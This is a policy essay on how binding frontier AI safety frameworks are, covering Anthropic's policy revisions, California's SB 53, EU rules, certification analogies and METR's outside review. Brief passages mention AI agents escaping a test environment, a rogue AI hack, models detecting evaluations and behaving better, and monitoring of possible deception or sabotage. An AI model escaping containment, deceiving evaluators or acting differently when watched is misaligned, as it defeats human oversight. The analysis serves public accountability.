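Developers of the most capable models also make safety promises to the public in their frontier AI frameworks, and anyone from a customer to a foreign government may rely on those promises. Until recently, a developer that broke one risked only criticism and perhaps a deception case. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their frameworks. How much this benefits the public depends on what a developer has promised and how easily it can change the promise.

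### The parts of a framework promise

Suppose a company that sells an AI agent to hospitals publishes this policy: "If our tests show that the agent can find and use stored passwords, we will add a second access control before selling it." The policy has a trigger (the test result) and an action (the second control). A hospital should ask who decides whether the trigger has been met, whether the company may change the policy, and what happens if the company breaks it. If the company alone runs the tests and can rewrite the policy just before a release, the promise is much weaker than it sounds.

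Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a pledge not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic would put in place a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If it couldn't do that in time, it would pause.

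The pledge also had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Someone who read only the opening pledge would have thought it firmer than it was.

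### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the company still promises some things regardless of what its competitors do. It will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and it will publish a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments."

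When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits to either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. It is mostly promising to keep people informed, and its promise about performance is much weaker. The hospital company could similarly promise to test every update or disclose afterwards that it hadn't. Anthropic also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

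Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless competitor close behind rules out both situations. That possibility worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy, so the promise doesn't apply in the case where the temptation to press on would be greatest. It also doesn't apply if Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, since both conditions require evidence.

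Anthropic admits that the trigger has been hard to put into practice, and an outsider would find it very difficult to tell whether it had been met. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research has sped up dramatically because of automation. Anthropic defines a dramatic speed-up as making two years' normal progress in one. In its example, normal progress multiplies "effective" computing power, which includes better algorithms, by 9 each year, so two years' progress in one would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic clarified that a large speed-up from AI tools would not meet this test if other factors slowed research by as much.

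Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic published five versions between February and July. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as letting the trust request outside reviews. Another reduced the group of employees guaranteed a completely unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

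If Anthropic breaks the policy, employees can report it internally, and the company promises to investigate and take corrective action. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Nobody outside the company gets compensation or a right to make it pause. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes unconditionally.

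In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause outside the two situations. In November, Amodei announced a pause in general releases, which is some evidence that the company didn't become indifferent to safety when it dropped the pledge.

### The arguments over dropping the pledge

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. By the time laboratory studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such unclear evidence persuades few people.

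It also argued that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. If Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks a unilateral pledge to pause was never a good idea. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that if staff concluded a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage Anthropic, with little public benefit if other developers carried on. He felt strong pressure as a result to find that the company's models were less capable or its safeguards stronger, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic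 to make any unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky also argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as someone runs a faster 5K when aiming for a personal record than for a world record. The old policy got many departments to work together on making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for weapons. But staff had no realistic way to meet its more distant security goals, so they had to choose between plans that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements that would not have met the requirements.

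Anthropic may have been unable to build the safeguards, but it could always have kept the promise by not training or deploying the model, which weakens the argument from impossibility. In Marušić's terms, whether to pause is up to the company, unlike the result of a lottery. Anthropic's real argument is that keeping the promise would do more harm than good. If one person had made the promise to another, that would be a reason to ask to be released from it. No single person can release a company from a promise to the public, so the company should make any right to revise it very clear at the start. Anthropic had reserved such a right, but Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

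The better argument is that the pledge gives an engineer a reason to write "medium" when writing "high" would trigger a shutdown. Dropping the pledge would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because a developer will still lose customers if it reports that its model is dangerous.

Williams and Freund were at first fairly negative about the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding risk reports. They also noted that Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They were less worried than others about the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely. After studying the new policy more closely, they came to view it more favorably, mainly because the roadmap and risk reports give the public more information.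 They also prefer an honest statement to a promise that a company won't keep.

Some harsher critics said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, and that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. American contract law has a similar idea, the illusory promise, which isn't binding because the person making it remains free not to perform. A duty to give notice before backing out is often enough to make such a promise binding. Anthropic's policy requires notice, but the notice can come on the day of the change.

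### An aim heard as a promise

Anthropic had already faced a dispute about whether it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities forward. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it said that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. It had trained its first Claude model in 2022 but released it to the public only when competing systems were nearly as good. A year after the statement, it launched Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its rivals on many common tests. Some people in the AI safety community accused the company of breaking its promise, but many Anthropic employees denied that it had ever made one.

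The published words support the employees. "We do not wish to" expresses a desire, and a person can act against a desire without breaking a promise. But the critics had some reason to read more into the statement. Some said they had also heard assurances in private conversations, which have no full public record. The company was asking safety researchers to work for it, or at least to think well of it, and it knew that many of them feared a race. It had also acted on its stated wish when doing so put it at some disadvantage, which made the wish look like a rule.

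If the speakers meant only to describe an aim, Harris would say that these listeners misunderstood them. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but less convincing once a company knows that many people have misunderstood it in the same way and that the misunderstanding helps it recruit. Anthropic could have cleared this up in 2023 by adding, "This is our current intention, and we may change it."

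Some critics say that when they complained about Anthropic's frontier AI development, employees told them the real, explicit commitment was the Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, these critics had particular reason to be upset when the company rewrote the policy.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 show how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a company has kept a promise, even when nobody disputes that it made one. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments, with no penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their systems for dangerous capabilities before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report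 publicly on what their systems can and can't do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

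These scores measure what the companies disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how it does so gets zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a promise to the public is of limited use if the public can't tell whether the company is keeping it. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. They also found some commitments underspecified. A company can keep a promise to "invest in" cybersecurity by spending almost any amount.

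### How California turned promises into duties

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

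The hospital company probably has no duties under this law, because it builds its agent on someone else's model. One hospital's patient records would also fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe. But the law could bind the company that supplies the model.

Under SB 53, a developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models used inside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum for any of them. In its analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. The developer chooses its promises, and the state can enforce them without showing that anyone relied on them or came to harm.

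Developers can still change or withdraw their promises. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission, and the justification doesn't have to be a good one. The wording also seems to let a company change its testing rules on 1 March, release a model under the new rules on 5 March and tell the public on 30 March, though a court might hold that the published version binds the company until then. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 on the same day as the policy, so it would have met this requirement.

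It is also unclear which of a developer's documents California's SB 53 covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it addresses the law in separate compliance documents. A developer might therefore make only modest promises in the document it labels as its legal framework and put more impressive ones elsewhere. However, the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the state could argue that this definition also covers the voluntary policy.

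Under the law, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most capable models or about how they manage it, whatever the document is called. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks.

This ban exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances." Under *Derry v Peek*, an honest speaker isn't liable for fraud however foolish the belief, but under SB 53, a developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless without having tested it could still be penalized. A developer that made a careful estimate and turned out to be wrong is protected, though it would not be if it had given an express warranty. The exception therefore suits forecasts well. If a developer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and one happens the next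 year, the state would have to look at how the developer arrived at the figure.

The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a required test has still failed to comply with it. A court might reduce the penalty if the developer acted in good faith, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. According to the Assembly committee, legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, removed a requirement for independent audits and added the good-faith exception to address opposition to the bill. Without audits, the state depends heavily on company reports and whistleblowers. The law protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they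 report a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so.

| Part of the promise | Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability threshold. | For a delay, a highly capable model plus evidence about competitors. | The developer chooses the thresholds and describes them. |
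| Action | Stronger safeguards, or a pause. | Keep existing protections and publish risk reports. Delay in two situations. | Whatever the developer has promised. |
| Who decides | The company. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust. | The company at first, then a court if the attorney general sues. |
| Right to revise | Yes, with an escape clause for competitors' conduct. | Yes, with notice by the day of the change. | Yes, with a published justification within 30 days. |
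| Consequence of breach | Mostly damage to its reputation, plus internal reporting and outside review of procedures. | Much the same. | Up to $1 million per violation. |

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. It says this approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups the three states' laws together, as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that such measures are the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

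New York's RAISE Act is somewhat stricter than California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not they have published a safety framework. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic and others have signed, gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply. A company can refuse to sign, but it must then show the European Commission by other means that it complies.

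Signatories must write a safety framework, set criteria for which risks are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. On paper, Anthropic therefore still has a commitment in Europe much like the one it dropped from its own policy. The commitment is less demanding than it sounds because each company proposes its own criteria, though the Commission can question them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

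### The first disputes

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place.

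OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this independence and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

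OpenAI's argument is more useful against the charge that it misstated its compliance than against the charge that it failed to follow its framework. If the framework really could be read both ways, OpenAI could say it was reasonable to state that it had complied. But a court would still have to decide what the framework required and whether OpenAI did it. In a contract dispute, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Courts are more cautious about imposing penalties under unclear rules, although here OpenAI wrote the rule itself, and the legislature asked for SB 53 to be read broadly to serve the law's purposes.

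OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release and explaining why. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets." The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legislators had narrowed several types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and a loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. Hospitals, for example, might want to know about an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers before it hurts anyone.

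The California Attorney General's Office investigated anyway, announcing a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and saying that the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The state sued OpenAI in November over deception and public nuisance, and it wants the company to give up profits from the challenged practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those profits could easily exceed $1 million, so older, more general laws may give the state more leverage than the law it wrote for AI.

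Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53, now says the law should go further. An expert quoted in the article suggested that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

### Do these laws reward vagueness and silence?

Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will spend at least four weeks testing every new model, while another promises "appropriate testing." If each has just one team test its latest model for a week, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A company's lawyers might therefore recommend the second wording. They could draw a similar lesson from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which ambiguity gave OpenAI a defense.

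SB 53 somewhat limits how vague a framework can be. A developer must describe its approach to each of the ten subjects, and a statement like "We take appropriate measures" arguably describes nothing. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish a compliant framework. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments for each new model, so readers can compare what companies did even when their promises are equally vague. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces.

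Anthropic's framework was also becoming less specific before California passed SB 53. In October 2024, the company removed a rule that its testers should use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and replaced a fixed safety margin between its current models and a capability threshold with more general requirements. It explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. That can be a good reason, since a company shouldn't have to run a useless test because it promised to two years earlier. The company could instead promise a minimum, such as a number of weeks for outside testing, and leave the choice of tests open. Still, the objection is serious, and would become more so if legislators raised the penalties without saying how specific a framework must be.

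Critics also worry that developers will say less about risk if they can be penalized for getting it wrong. The ban on false statements seems unlikely to have much of this effect, because it exempts careful estimates, and large developers must still publish summaries of their assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The ban covers what a developer says about risks from its own models, so it doesn't apply to Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly, which was about AI in general.

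The duty to comply with a framework could do more to discourage candor. If a company has promised to pause when a model crosses a threshold, admitting that the model has crossed it creates a legal duty to stop. This adds to the pressure that Karnofsky described. Dropping every promise that is burdensome to keep would relieve the pressure, but those promises matter most. The company also decides what the test results mean, and it would be better if someone who doesn't work for the developer judged whether the threshold had been crossed.

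### Frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

SB 53 does not compensate victims, but it leaves their other legal remedies in place. Someone harmed by an AI system might therefore sue for negligence and argue that the developer's own framework shows what a careful company would have done. If the supplier of the hospital agent's model promised to monitor it for attempts to steal passwords, then switched the monitoring off to save money, the hospital would want to show that promise to a jury.

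American courts often admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they don't treat the rules as conclusive. New York's highest court ruled in 2005, in a case about an injured operagoer, that breaking an internal rule isn't even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise, a company that set itself high standards could be worse off in court than one that set none. That concern is sensible for internal rules but weaker for a published promise, because other people may have relied on the promise and taken fewer precautions of their own.

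A modest framework doesn't protect a developer either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found two tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios and so missed a storm warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires. By the same reasoning, if every AI developer promised only "appropriate testing," a court could still decide that care requires more. The legislature seems to have reasoned similarly, since it wrote in SB 53 that safety would depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

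SB 53 may also give frameworks more weight in court. California law presumes negligence when someone violates a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was designed to prevent, to a person it was designed to protect. Because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, a victim could argue that a developer violated the statute by breaking a promise in its framework. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

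This argument would be strongest after a catastrophe, such as an AI-run cyberattack that killed dozens of hospital patients. It would probably fail for the hospital whose agent opened some records, because SB 53 wasn't designed to prevent harm that small. The hospital could still use the supplier's promise as ordinary evidence of what reasonable care required. But it might first have to overcome the rules that bar many negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is the only kind it would have suffered.

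## What a signature, a certificate or an outside review adds

Developers usually publish their safety frameworks in the company's name, without any individual's signature. In some other fields, a named person has to sign or an outside body has to check the work before anyone can use the product. Like Peirce's witness swearing an affidavit, a signer accepts in advance a penalty for being wrong. But signers vouch for different things. An engineer might attest to an outcome (this bridge will carry 40 tons), to a process (we inspected every weld) or only to a belief (I know of no cracks). A driver who hears that an engineer signed for the bridge will probably assume the engineer vouched for how much it can carry.

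### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer has to seal the structural drawings for most large buildings. By sealing them, the engineer attests that they prepared or directly supervised the design, and takes professional responsibility for it. The seal does not guarantee that the building will stand, because an engineer who used ordinary professional skill generally isn't liable if it collapses anyway. Owners and building officials rely on the seal, and in many states injured members of the public can sue the engineer for negligence. The engineer can also lose their license.

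In July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. During construction, the steel fabricator had proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead of from the roof, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, argued that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the fabricator. Missouri revoked his license and that of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan. An appeals court upheld the discipline in 1988, holding that Gillum's seal made him responsible for the work even if he delegated it.

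An engineer at the company selling AI agents to hospitals could sign a statement that the agents' access controls work, but would probably have no professional license to lose if the statement were false. The body that writes American engineering licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because few people took it. A licensing board would also need an agreed standard of competent work, and engineers have had much longer to agree on how to design a suspended walkway than on how to test an AI agent.

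### The chief executive's certificate

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They attest that they have read the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and fairly presents the company's finances. Besides stating these beliefs, they attest to a process by certifying that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have recently evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

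Investors rely on these certificates, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue an officer over a false one. A separate section of the act covers a similar certificate and makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it doesn't comply. An officer who does so willfully faces up to 20 years in prison.

The words "based on my knowledge" can give a signer a good defense. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had kept it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In a civil case four years later, a judge ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

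The half of the certificate that covers process is a more useful model for AI, because an officer can't answer for the controls by saying that nobody reported a problem. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. An executive who had certified the monitoring of that environment would have had to account for the monitoring, even if the escape came as a complete surprise.

### The European declaration of conformity

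Under Article 47 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must sign a declaration that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. By signing, the provider "shall assume responsibility for compliance," according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider must keep the declaration up to date and available to national authorities for ten years.

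A named person signs the declaration on the company's behalf, and the company pays any fine. Unlike an American chief executive, the company can't limit the declaration to what it knows. The declaration covers compliance and doesn't promise that the system will never hurt anyone. It is mainly for regulators, and the act doesn't give a patient a right to damages if the declaration is false.

For most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and deciding who gets public benefits, the provider also checks the system. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, and products such as medical devices follow the procedures in their own safety laws. The hospital company's billing agent probably isn't high-risk. A system for deciding which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk, but the company could assess it itself unless it also counted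 as a medical device.

The duty is formally in force but has almost no effect yet, because the requirements that providers must declare they meet have been postponed. Under the amended *Article 113*, the act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the exceptions don't mention the part containing Article 47. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, the requirements for them and most of their providers' duties. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

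Some systems will be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that wants to avoid the declaration therefore has a reason to launch early and change little afterward, although that would be hard for an AI company whose competitors release new models every few months.

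### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. To put the CE mark on them, which signals that a product meets EU rules, PIP needed a notified body to approve its design file and quality system. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved both and visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008. Its inspectors announced every visit in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before they arrived, so more announced visits might not have uncovered it either.

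French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP soon went out of business, so patients sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sought €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court agreed that certification was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for recovering damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

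Patients did better in France, but the litigation took years. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable to some of the women for negligence. One of the problems was that PIP's records showed it had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making.

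TÜV had never promised the women that their implants were safe. Any liability it had was for doing its own work carelessly, and the women spent about a decade finding out whether it owed them a duty to do that work with care. The EU has since tightened the rules, and notified bodies must now visit manufacturers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

Surprise visits may be harder to arrange for AI, because even when an evaluator arrives at the office unannounced, the model may detect the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

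### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to give the ministry independent advice on BAE's work.

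Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, and that a careful one could have prevented the accident. The people who prepared the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified," and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where BAE presented the work, and later signed off the safety case when it should not have.

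The backing of three organizations makes the safety case more reassuring if each checked it independently. If each had a 20% chance of missing a given hazard, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if two of them simply trust the third, the chance is still 20%. More signatures may even make things worse, because each signer can assume that someone else checked the case.

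An earlier air force inquiry found that the safety case rated a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable, although the fleet had been reporting about 40 fuel leaks a year. Anyone with access to the maintenance records could have questioned that rating. An AI developer's reviewers should likewise read incident logs as well as the safety argument the company gives them.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of trying to show that a system was safe. Anthropic already calls its document a risk report, but its staff still have to argue that the risk is acceptable for the company to keep using its models.

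### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage their AI work, published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to have an AI policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess risks and effects on the public, and correct problems it finds. An outside certification body audits the company, typically issues a certificate for three years, and returns each year for a smaller audit. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

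The certifier attests that the management system met the standard when audited, within the scope given on the certificate. It doesn't attest that any model is safe. The standard mostly lets the company decide how much risk to accept, so the hospital company could keep its certificate after its agent opened patient records, as long as it had assessed that risk and handled the incident properly. The certificate might also cover the company's chatbot but not its agent, so a hospital should check the scope.

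The company risks losing the certificate, and the certifier risks losing its accreditation. A hospital that relied on the certificate would normally have no contract with the certifier. If the hospital sued the certifier for negligence, it would face some of the same questions as the PIP patients. Its case would also be harder because no EU law requires this certificate to sell AI.

### Who signs off a frontier model

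At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually have the final say on a risk assessment. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave the decision to "the appropriate corporate governance body" without naming an official.

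These rules settle who makes the decision inside the company, but they don't make anyone certify to the public, under a personal penalty, what tests the company ran or what it found. If a release goes badly, outsiders can at least easily identify two people at Anthropic who should explain why they approved it, whereas they wouldn't know whom to ask at Google DeepMind.

### METR's review of Anthropic

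METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published the most detailed outside opinions on a developer's risk reports. In August 2026, Anthropic argued there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. It gave four main reasons: the models probably couldn't do much in secret, the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. Anthropic also included a review by Claude, but Claude is its own model, so that review doesn't really count as an outside opinion.

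On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

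This disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the shared conclusion. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, the next model may be safe too, provided the safeguards keep up. If it is low because the models aren't capable enough, the assurance weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic is trying to build those as part of its business. A customer who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the disagreement.

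METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact parts of it, but did neither. Readers therefore got METR's complete opinion without all the evidence for it, so they couldn't tell exactly what weaknesses METR had seen.

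Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight." They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but not check its claims against the company's logs. They were similarly limited to TÜV's inspectors reading PIP's paperwork, but they disclosed this limit to the public.

### The new access terms

METR had begun that review before Anthropic offered evaluators better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also said that evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no equity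 in the company.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still make METR redact certain sensitive findings, but METR may disclose that it has made redactions and whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material.

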